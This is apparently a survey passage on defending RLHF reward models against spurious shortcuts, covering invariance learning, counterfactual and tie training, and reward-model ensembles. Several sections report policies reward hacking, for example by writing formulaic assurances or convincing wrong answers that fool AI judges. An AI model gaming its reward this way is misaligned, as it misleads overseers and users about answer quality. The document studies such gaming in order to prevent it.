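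Now suppose that judges choose the restating answer 85% of the time in both sources. The pooled model's predictions are then right for each source, both slopes are zero, and its loss of 0.71 is the lowest possible. No value of λ will make the model ignore restating, because IRM treats a spurious feature as real if it behaves the same way in every source.

### Tests on text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three text collections. They created artificial links between the labels and a feature of the text. Each link was stronger in one training source than in the other, and was reversed for testing. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, because it had stopped using features that still predicted the labels there. When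 the link was equally strong in both sources, IRM had no advantage.

They also used real biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession. They resampled the biographies into two sources, where the correlation held 99% and 80% of the time, and reversed the correlation for testing. IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%.

In both cases, though, the researchers built the sources to expose a bias they knew about. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier studies that used naturally occurring genres or domains as sources and found little or no consistent benefit. In their own experiments, they trained only a final linear layer on a small, frozen language model, whereas developers usually train the whole reward model.

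### One set of data, two stories

Suppose nobody recorded which source each comparison came from. The pooled data from the first version of the example then reduce to four numbers:

| The answer the judge chose | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Accurate and restating | 63.75% |
| Restating only | 21.25% |
| Accurate only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

The pooled numbers would be exactly the same if judges chose the restating answer 85% of the time in both sources, but the accurate answer 80% of the time in source 1 and 70% in source 2. Restating, not accuracy, is then the stable feature. With source labels, IRM finds the stable feature in either case. Without them, a method produces the same model in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. People know that accuracy matters from outside the data, where accuracy and restating are just two columns of numbers.

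Lin and colleagues proved that this problem arises for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels in their setting. A different data-generating process can produce the same distribution while making at least one spurious feature invariant, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

Side information can settle the matter, and it does not have to be a ready-made list of sources. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns how to divide the data from extra variables such as the time or place of collection. They proved that it finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and that it can fail if either does not:

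1. Once the invariant features are known, the side information adds nothing to the prediction of the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on the side information changes its link to the label.

A test of ZIN used photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize smiles and gender was the spurious clue. ZIN was given annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses", but not the gender labels. With one such annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With four it was 63.5%, and with seven 67.3%. IRM, which was given a division of the data based on gender, reached 75.0%.

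For preference data, the time of each judgement may be the easiest side information to get. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the annotators. They also propose, but have not yet measured, that stressful working conditions shift what annotators reward. Dividing the data by month might expose such a shift if conditions changed over time, but dividing it by annotator would not if all the annotators worked under the same conditions.

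Preference data can easily violate the first condition. Suppose experts value technical detail and beginners do not. Dividing the comparisons by expertise then makes a real quality look unstable, and the method discards it. Dividing by domain can cause the same problem if, say, brevity matters in chat but not in essays. A developer therefore needs reason to believe that the groups want the same things and differ only in their biases.

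### Inferring the sources

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tried to manufacture the missing division from the data themselves. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples into two groups so that its invariance penalty is as large as possible.
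3. Train a new model on the two groups with IRM or a similar method.

If the reference model in the example relies only on restating, the worst division for it puts the comparisons where the judge chose the restating answer in one group and the rest in the other. Restating then always agrees with the judge in one group and never in the other, while accuracy agrees 75% of the time in both, so the new model correctly discards restating. But if the reference model relies only on accuracy, the same steps divide the data by whether the judge chose the accurate answer, and the new model discards accuracy and keeps restating.

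Experiments with coloured digits show both outcomes. In the standard version, the digit's shape is the real feature, and colour predicts the label better than shape in training but misleads in testing. Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, reached 68.4% test accuracy, against 65.5% for IRM with source labels and 13.8% for ordinary training. When they reduced the label noise until shape was the better predictor, ordinary training learned shape and EIIL failed. Lin and colleagues built a version in which colour is the real feature, and EIIL scored 17.8% on it, far below ordinary training (80.1%) and IRM with source labels (84.7%).

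EIIL doesn't need source labels, but it assumes that ordinary training mostly learns the shortcut. Creager and colleagues suggest checking this assumption with validation data from a shifted distribution, and using a reference model that does much worse there. The check requires data in which the shortcut stops working, and a defender may not have such data for a shortcut nobody has identified.

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies inferred groups to policy training. A classifier repeatedly divides the policy's answers into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, and training penalizes the difference. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty to the group with higher rewards. On prompts that invite harmful answers, GPT-4 preferred a Llama 2 model trained this way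 to one trained with an ordinary KL penalty in 40.4% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary one in 25.9%. Without the group penalty, the figures were 31.1% and 30.1%. However, the method equalizes the proxy reward between easy and hard cases, so it does not penalize a shortcut that earns both groups the same reward.

### How different the sources must be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how much the sources have to differ in a model with linear relationships and normally distributed noise. Their measure of diversity, γ, is roughly the largest gap between any two sources in the average value of a spurious feature, among examples with the same real features. If the spurious features have the same link to the label in all sources, no amount of data can separate them from the real ones. If γ is above zero and the sources differ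 in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each source is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E · γ²),

where d is the number of features, k the number of real ones and E the number of sources. Halving γ quadruples the data required, so a few very different annotator groups can be worth more than many similar ones.

The condition about directions matters because features that are unstable individually can form a combination that stays the same across sources. Suppose chosen answers exceed rejected ones by 1.0 points on restating and 0.5 on neat formatting in source 1, and by 2.0 and 1.5 in source 2. Both features are unstable, but restating minus formatting is 0.5 in both sources, so a score can keep using that combination. A third source with a different pattern would show that the combination is unstable too. In general, Zhou and colleagues' guarantee needs at least one more source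 than there are independent spurious directions. A reward model with 16 such directions would need 17 sources, though fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

In synthetic data with 20 features, four of them real, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of selected features that were real from 20%, the rate expected from random selection, to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also proved that, if a certain search problem is hard, then in some cases no efficient algorithm can find the real features even though the data are sufficient to identify them. Exhaustive search would find them but takes exponentially long.

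They recommend that developers check an existing reward model by computing each internal feature's correlation with the label in every source, then taking the difference between that feature's highest and lowest correlations. If the median difference across features is small, collecting data from new kinds of sources will usually help more than collecting more from the same ones. A large median doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a single shortcut can still be stable across sources while most features vary.

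### Annotators with different biases

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can recover the non-spurious factors behind people's preferences even without a surrogate (a measured stand-in for the spurious factors, such as answer length). This seems to contradict the impossibility theorem.

The theorem assumes several annotators, each of whom rewards some subset of the underlying factors. The method recovers the factors that all the annotators share, possibly in a transformed form that keeps the same information. For example, if one annotator's judgements depend on factors 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another's on 3, 4 and 5, it recovers 3 and 4. The shared factors are the right ones if every annotator responds to all the real factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. The proof also requires that each annotator's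 reward is a weighted sum of factors and that the answers and weights vary enough.

These assumptions remove the conflict. Lin and colleagues' theorem is about pooled inputs and labels, while Ng and colleagues need to know which annotator gave each reward, so each annotator acts as a source. Requiring that no bias is shared by all annotators serves the same purpose as the diversity condition. The method counts a confident tone as a real factor if all annotators favour it, and drops factual accuracy from the shared set if one annotator ignores it.

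The experiments cover only the easier case in which the spurious attribute is known, so they do not test this theorem. In one of them, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that the phrase correlated with correctness in training, then varied that correlation in testing. In another, they linked positive shoe reviews with colour and negative ones with size. The table gives each reward model's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

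| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The ordinary model did worse than random scores in both tests. But the models were small, built on the BERT language model, and the researchers specified which attribute their method should remove.

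### Separating features without source labels

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which splits the language model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation. CausalRM uses neither source labels nor a list of spurious attributes.

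Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences about chatbot answers. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. Only one answer therefore had the prefix in 68% of pairs, and it was the chosen answer in 94% of those. For testing, they added the prefix to 30% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones.

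| Reward model | Accuracy on altered test data | Change from training and testing on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM, which only limits information | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

Without the added prefix, CausalRM was 85.6% accurate on unfamiliar mathematics problems, and the ordinary reward model was 83.0% accurate. Policies trained against the two models solved 89.6% and 83.1% of such problems, respectively.

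These results are encouraging because CausalRM was trained without any information identifying the prefix as spurious. But Yang and colleagues do not prove that the causal part contains only real causes, and Lin and colleagues' theorem rules out such a proof from pooled data without further assumptions. In one respect, the training objective even works against separating real causes from spurious features, because it removes anything that predicts the preference from the non-causal part, including spurious features. In the worked example, restating predicts choices better than accuracy does, so nothing in the objective favours accuracy. CausalRM's success must therefore depend on some property of the data or the language model that may not hold for the next shortcut.

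### Stable biases and missing answers

Invariance learning is best suited to shortcuts that nobody has named but that vary in the data. The shortcut must vary between answers, and its link to the judges' choices must also differ between sources that the developer can tell apart. Removing a bias that all annotators share to the same degree takes other information, such as pairs of answers that the defender already knows to be equally good.

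Training on several sources cannot detect shortcuts that are nearly absent from the data, because no source contains enough examples to show how they relate to the judges' choices. The penalty also does little to control how the model scores answers that use these shortcuts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that matches the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data and an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. Its penalty is tiny, yet on sufficiently different data it fails just as the ordinary model does. Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards those inputs.

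## Training on pairs of answers that deserve the same score

Invariance learning cannot remove a bias that every data source shares. A developer can supply the information needed to remove it by adding pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways. If the reward model scores such a pair unequally, it is responding to something that should not affect the score. Training can then shrink the gap even if nobody has identified the cause, but the pairs are hard to produce.

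### How CROME writes its pairs

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues left the writing to a language model. Their method, CROME, adds two kinds of pair to ordinary preference data:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, reads a question and its two answers and lists five qualities that matter, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. For each quality, Gemini makes the chosen answer worse or the rejected answer better, changing as little else as it can. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
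3. CROME also takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model learns to score them equally.
4. CROME then drops the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well.

In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. To reduce accuracy, Gemini replaced the claim that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter. To reduce clarity, it deleted the explanations of how each cause leads to warming, which also made the answer shorter. A reward model trained on the original and the shortened answer could learn that longer answers are better. CROME needs the third step because attaching the same two answers to an unrelated question keeps the difference in length but makes the explanations worthless.

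### What CROME improved

Srivastava and colleagues expanded a set of about 60,000 comparisons to about 3.5 times its original size. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two answers, and on reWordBench, which alters the same material in ways that should not matter, such as typos, paraphrases or extra quotation marks. CROME had not trained on these alterations, so reWordBench is a fair test of shortcuts the defender did not list. The table gives accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts.

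| Reward model | RewardBench, compares two answers | reWordBench, compares two answers | RewardBench, scores one answer | reWordBench, scores one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

CROME gained most in the version that compares two answers. Reinforcement learning usually needs a score for a single answer, and in the version that gives one, CROME led RRM by only 2 points on RewardBench and 4 on reWordBench. Part of the reWordBench gain comes from CROME being more accurate in general. By the researchers' measure, the two-answer version of CROME lost 19.8% of its accuracy under the alterations, and RRM lost 21.5%.

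They also used the reward models for best-of-n selection, with GPT-4 comparing the selected answers. At n = 4, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%. At n = 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. The ratio stayed at about two to one, while the share of ties fell.

On harmful prompts, choosing from more answers made the chosen answers less safe with both reward models, though less so with CROME. As n rose from 2 to 32, the share of these prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME. Srivastava and colleagues read the gains at larger n as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features. But 32 answers have only a 0.3% chance of including a type that appears once in 10,000, and the study did not test reinforcement learning, which would sample far more.

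### What the writing model has to get right

CROME's designers are right that it needs no list of spurious attributes, but it does require a correct list of the qualities that make an answer good and a language model that can change one of those qualities at a time.

Language models can get the list of qualities wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a model-written grading rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer with the right capital and a factual error elsewhere earned full reward. In CROME's global-warming example, Gemini named conciseness as one of the five qualities and listed omitting essential details as one way to increase it. A rewrite that left out those details to be more concise would teach the reward model to prefer a worse answer.

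Keeping rewrites faithful is a separate problem. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini to write the rewrites, accuracy on reWordBench fell from 72.7% to 67.9%, still above RRM. A developer can check how faithful rewrites are before using them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the intended property and little else, although one of the two also wrote the rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) instead makes simple substitutions by rule and discards any that differ too much from the original or, in mathematics and code, alter key elements such as numbers. Such rules are safer, but they vary only the surface features their author thought of.

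Srivastava and colleagues support CROME with a theorem in which the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes perfect rewrites that leave every spurious attribute unchanged, so the rewritten pairs do not constrain the weights of those attributes. The proof sets these weights to zero by choosing the smallest weights that fit the rewritten pairs alone, but CROME also trains on the original comparisons, in which spurious attributes do predict the choice. In practice, much of the correction has to come from the equal-score pairs, and every version of CROME that included some kind of equal-score pair beat the version with none.

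The pairs that use unrelated questions also leave a loophole. Srivastava and colleagues explain that these pairs teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model that learned exactly this would still give a relevant answer extra points for its bullets.

### Why more comparisons do not help

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows why collecting more preference data, a simpler remedy, usually does not eliminate the influence of spurious features. The paper analyzes direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the answer's score and fits it with the same loss as a reward model, so the argument also applies to reward models.

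Suppose the score is a weighted sum of one real feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, restating the question. Scale both so that the squared difference within a pair averages 1. When score differences are small, the fitted weight on restating is

2(s − ρa) / (1 − ρ²).

Here a is the average amount by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one on accuracy, and s is the same average for restating. The term ρ is the average product of the two differences, which measures how closely they move together.

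Restating can get a nonzero weight because it predicts the winner directly. With ρ = 0 and s = 0.2, its weight is 0.4. It can also get a nonzero weight because it is correlated with accuracy. With s = 0, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, its weight is −0.4, so the model penalizes a harmless habit. More comparisons from the same source improve the estimates of a, s and ρ but don't change their true values, so the weight still doesn't converge to zero.

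However, the two effects cancel if s = ρa. This happens when judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula using only the real features and the model measures those features perfectly. A real reward model measures accuracy imperfectly, so restating can still help it predict the judge's choice.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network and tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons, according to their account for general readers, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*.

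### What one tie does

Their remedy, tie training, adds ties, which are pairs of equally accurate answers, to the comparisons and picks the "winner" of each by a coin flip. Because the winner is random, restating doesn't help predict it. Restating can't help by correlating with accuracy either, because the two answers are equally accurate.

If the model scores the two answers m points apart, the average loss over the two possible labels is

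tie loss = −½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

CROME uses this same loss for its equal-score pairs, and it is lowest, at 0.69, when m = 0. In the earlier example, judges choose the more accurate answer 75% of the time and the restating answer 85% of the time. Ordinary fitting gives restating a lead of 1.73 points, and the loss on a tied pair whose answers differ only in restating is 1.03. If the coin flip picks the restating answer, the update widens the gap with a strength of only 0.15, because the model already gave that result a probability of 85%. If it picks the other answer, the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.85. On average, training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.35.

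Fitting the example again with different proportions of ties gives these leads:

| Ties as a share of the training data | Lead for accuracy | Lead for restating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Once ties make up about 31% of the data, an accurate answer that does not restate the question outscores an inaccurate one that does.

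Ties with larger spurious differences do more. In the small-difference approximation, and if the spurious features vary equally and independently, ties reduce the spurious weights to at most this fraction of their former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ),

where α is the share of ordinary comparisons, and λ and τ are the mean squared spurious differences in ordinary comparisons and in ties. With 30% ties and τ equal to λ, the fraction is 70%. If τ is five times λ, it is 32%.

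Moya and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data. On test data that reversed those correlations, the model was 64% accurate after ordinary training and 87% accurate after tie training. Both versions were 92% accurate on data like the training data. When the tied hotels differed little in the irrelevant details, tie training produced only 77% accuracy on the reversed test, even with the same amount of data.

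### Who decides that two answers are equal

The two answers do not need to deserve exactly the same score, and the hotel experiment used near-ties. A reader of the general account asked what happens when the judge deciding which answers are equal makes mistakes. Suppose a quick judge rewards answers that look good, and a careful judge is better but still imperfect. The researchers agreed that ties chosen by the careful judge cannot take the model beyond that judge's standard. These ties can still reduce the model's reliance on whatever fools only the quick judge.

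When two answers are nearly equal, choosing the preferred one by coin flip may be safer than asking even a careful judge which is slightly better. Spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is small, so the judge's verdicts could reinforce the bias. A developer could instead build pairs in which the better answer lacks the spurious feature. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better* acknowledges that such a pair corrects more than a tie does, but a developer can build one only for a feature they can name.

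### Choosing which ties to use

Ties cost money to produce and take computing time to train on, and many have almost no effect. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues start from the fact that a tie's average push on the score gap has strength ½ · tanh(m/2), where m is the size of the gap. The push is zero if the model already scores the answers equally, 0.23 for a gap of one point and 0.38 for two, and it levels off at 0.5.

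The direction in which a tie shifts the model also matters, because correcting one feature can increase reliance on another. Their first theorem shows that the best way to choose any fixed number of ties is to rank them by their predicted effect on the model's total reliance on spurious features and take the top of the list. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that ordinary training has converged, and that the added ties have little total weight. Computing the ranking also requires knowing which features are spurious.

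A second theorem removes that last requirement. It proves that someone who sees only the score gaps should choose the ties with the largest gaps. The expected effect of a tie with gap m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a four-point gap has about eight times the expected effect of a one-point gap. The theorem holds on average, and it also assumes that spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data. In practice, the developer trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, scores every candidate tie, keeps those with the largest gaps and trains again from the start.

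The experiments tested accuracy on data with the spurious correlations reversed. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always the better one, but it also usually contained more blue diamonds. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds.

| Task | Ties chosen by score gap | Randomly chosen ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum model | 100 | about 300 |
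| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels, Llama-3.2-1B | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis, Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties each, choosing them by score gap gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for choosing them at random, and 68.4% compared with 59.3% on emojis. The correction can reduce accuracy where the shortcut still works. Using all 2,000 emoji ties lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%. With all 2,000 hotel ties, a model retrained from the start reached 95.3% on the reversed test, while one that continued from the earlier model reached 80.2% and still gave very different scores to equally good answers.

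Selecting ties by score gap has a risk that these experiments could not reveal, because the researchers built their ties to be equal. When a person or a language model judges which pairs are tied, some of those pairs will contain a better answer. A competent reward model will often score that answer much higher, so the selection will favour the mistaken ties, and training on them will weaken the model's preference for a real quality. A developer should therefore recheck the selected ties before using them, which takes less work than checking them all.

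### Features that no tie varies

In the weighted-sum model, training on a tie changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ in that feature, so ties don't change the weight of a feature that never differs within a tie. If two features always change together, ties correct only their combined effect. Suppose a model wrongly adds one point for restating the question and subtracts one point for neat formatting. If one answer in a tie has both features and the other has neither, their scores are already equal, so training on that tie corrects neither error.

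In theory, training on a sufficiently varied set of ties will shrink the weights even on features that nobody has thought of, provided the ties happen to vary those features. The experiments do not test this, because the researchers knew which hotel details and emojis were spurious and wrote the procedure that changed them. CROME and RRM pair answers with unrelated questions, which does not require knowing which features are spurious. But the theory does not cover those pairs, because the answers usually differ in real content as well. Moya and colleagues consider it an open question how to build a useful pool for an unknown feature.

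If a shortcut almost never appears in the reference policy's answers, it will rarely appear in ties made from them. Ties are also unsuited to correcting shortcuts that earn high scores for worthless answers. A worthless answer does not deserve the same score as a good one, so correcting its score takes an ordinary comparison that it loses, and someone has to find the answer first.

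## Combining several reward models

Reward models trained separately often disagree about types of answer that rarely appear in their training comparisons. One model may overrate such an answer by accident while four others score it correctly. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several models, can therefore block a shortcut that nobody has found. It fails when all its members overrate the same answer.

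### Three rules

Suppose five reward models each score a good answer 2. They score a worthless answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Developers commonly use one of three rules to combine such scores:

- The mean gives the worthless answer 2.4, so it beats the good one.
- The minimum gives it 0, so it loses.
- The mean minus a disagreement penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the scores. The variance here is 1.44, so at λ = 0.5 the worthless answer gets 2.4 − 0.72 = 1.68 and loses.

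Using the lowest score from several reward models works as long as one model scores the shortcut correctly, but it also means that a good answer gets a low score if any one model underrates it. If each of five models independently underrates a good answer 10% of the time, the lowest score underrates it 41% of the time.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. A model that scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the other models do fits the comparisons equally well, but it would nearly always set the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean does not have this problem, because a constant shift in one model's scores changes the mean equally for all answers to a prompt.

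### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They treat an answer's score as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them:

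cautious score = minimum over Q of [average score under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

This is the trade-off from KL-penalized training with the sign of the score reversed, so the solution has a similar form. The adversary multiplies the probability of each score by exp(−score/β) and rescales. Substituting that back gives

cautious score = −β · log(average of exp(−score/β)).

If β is very large, the adversary can hardly change the probabilities, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

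For the worthless answer in the example, the exact formula and the normal version give:

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −12.00 |

At β = 0.2, the normal version falls below the lowest of the five members' scores, which no distribution over those scores could produce.

Each rule therefore makes an assumption about uncertainty. The mean assumes it is too small to matter, the minimum allows for reward models that are arbitrarily wrong, and the disagreement penalty assumes roughly normal errors. The disagreement penalty also needs a good estimate of the variance, but with five members the typical error in that estimate is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues get a default value for λ by setting β equal to the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that β and the KL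 penalty need not match.

A defender has to choose to penalize uncertainty, because probability theory alone does not require it. The same paper includes a Bayesian derivation that reverses the signs and gives μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the scores of uncertain answers.

If all five models score the worthless answer 3, the cautious formula returns 3 for every β. None of these rules corrects an error that all the models share.

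### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of overrating a particular shortcut, independently of the others. Taking the minimum of their scores fails only if all five overrate it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If there is also a 20% chance that all five share the error, perhaps because they learned it from the same data, the minimum fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0024, or about 20%.

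| Models | Minimum fails, independent errors only | Minimum fails, with a 20% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

Those odds are for one shortcut, but a policy can try many during training. Suppose there are 1,000 possible shortcuts, and the models' errors on one are unrelated to their errors on the others. About two shortcuts would get past five independent models, and the chance that at least one does is 91%. With ten independent models, that chance drops to 0.6%. With shared errors, about 200 of the 1,000 get through no matter how many models the developer adds.

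### The experiments of 2023

Early evidence on ensembles for language-model rewards came from models that are small by today's standards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with ensembles of five reward models. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

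Under best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline when the ensemble used the minimum or the disagreement penalty. It did decline with the mean when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single models. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced reward hacking, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five.

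The design favoured ensembles. A gold model produced the labels and the label flips were random, so the labels contained no systematic human bias that all the members could learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

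The extra diversity from different pretraining helped. In one test, the largest reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, and an even larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the reference policy's. Summaries chosen by averaging over models with different pretraining won 90.0% of the comparisons, compared with 87.3% for averaging over models that differed only in fine-tuning and an average of 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

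Even the ensembles with different pretraining missed some shortcuts. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Policies trained to summarize well wrote summaries twice as long as before, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short ones with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data, so their scores agree and don't reveal the error.

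### What averaging converges to

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) later proved a theorem that explains both the gains and the failures. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from the same training procedure, averages their scores and trains a policy to the exact optimum under a fixed KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average score over all the models the procedure could produce. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

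The ensemble approaches the best possible policy if the mean reward function r̄ equals the true reward, but if the procedure has a bias, the ensemble approaches the policy that scores best under the biased reward.

The theorem does not establish how many models are enough. Its worst-case constant is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. For M = 2, that is about 55 at β = 1 and 2.4 billion at β = 0.2. The paper also has no ensemble experiments.

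Independent errors can still bias the average if they all point the same way. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, and each model has a 30% chance of scoring a worthless type of answer 2 instead of 0. The mean score for that type over many models approaches 0.6. If the type starts as one answer in 10,000, then at β = 0.2 it makes up 0.2% of the optimal policy's answers under the averaged score, compared with 69% under a single model that scores it 2. At β = 0.05, it makes up 94% even under the averaged score.

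### Training against a group of judges

More recent experiments have tested whether a policy can exploit several language-model judges at once. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

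Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging log probabilities is already fairly cautious, since one evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 1% lowers the reward a lot. But because one of the four was the model in training, the evaluators were less independent than they could have been.

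Showing the evaluator some true answers worked better than adding more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the true answer on 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer on 1%.

Taking the minimum score across reward models can fail too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model on GSM8K with its written reasoning suppressed, which kept its accuracy near 20%. An answer counted as good only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. Training raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, without improving accuracy. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in the reward accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after, so the policy had learned errors that were convincing in general.

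Some judges resisted these errors when they had to produce their own answer first. One judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. When a policy was trained against this judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This approach needs a task with a definite answer and a judge that can solve it. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made a small judge slightly easier to exploit, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

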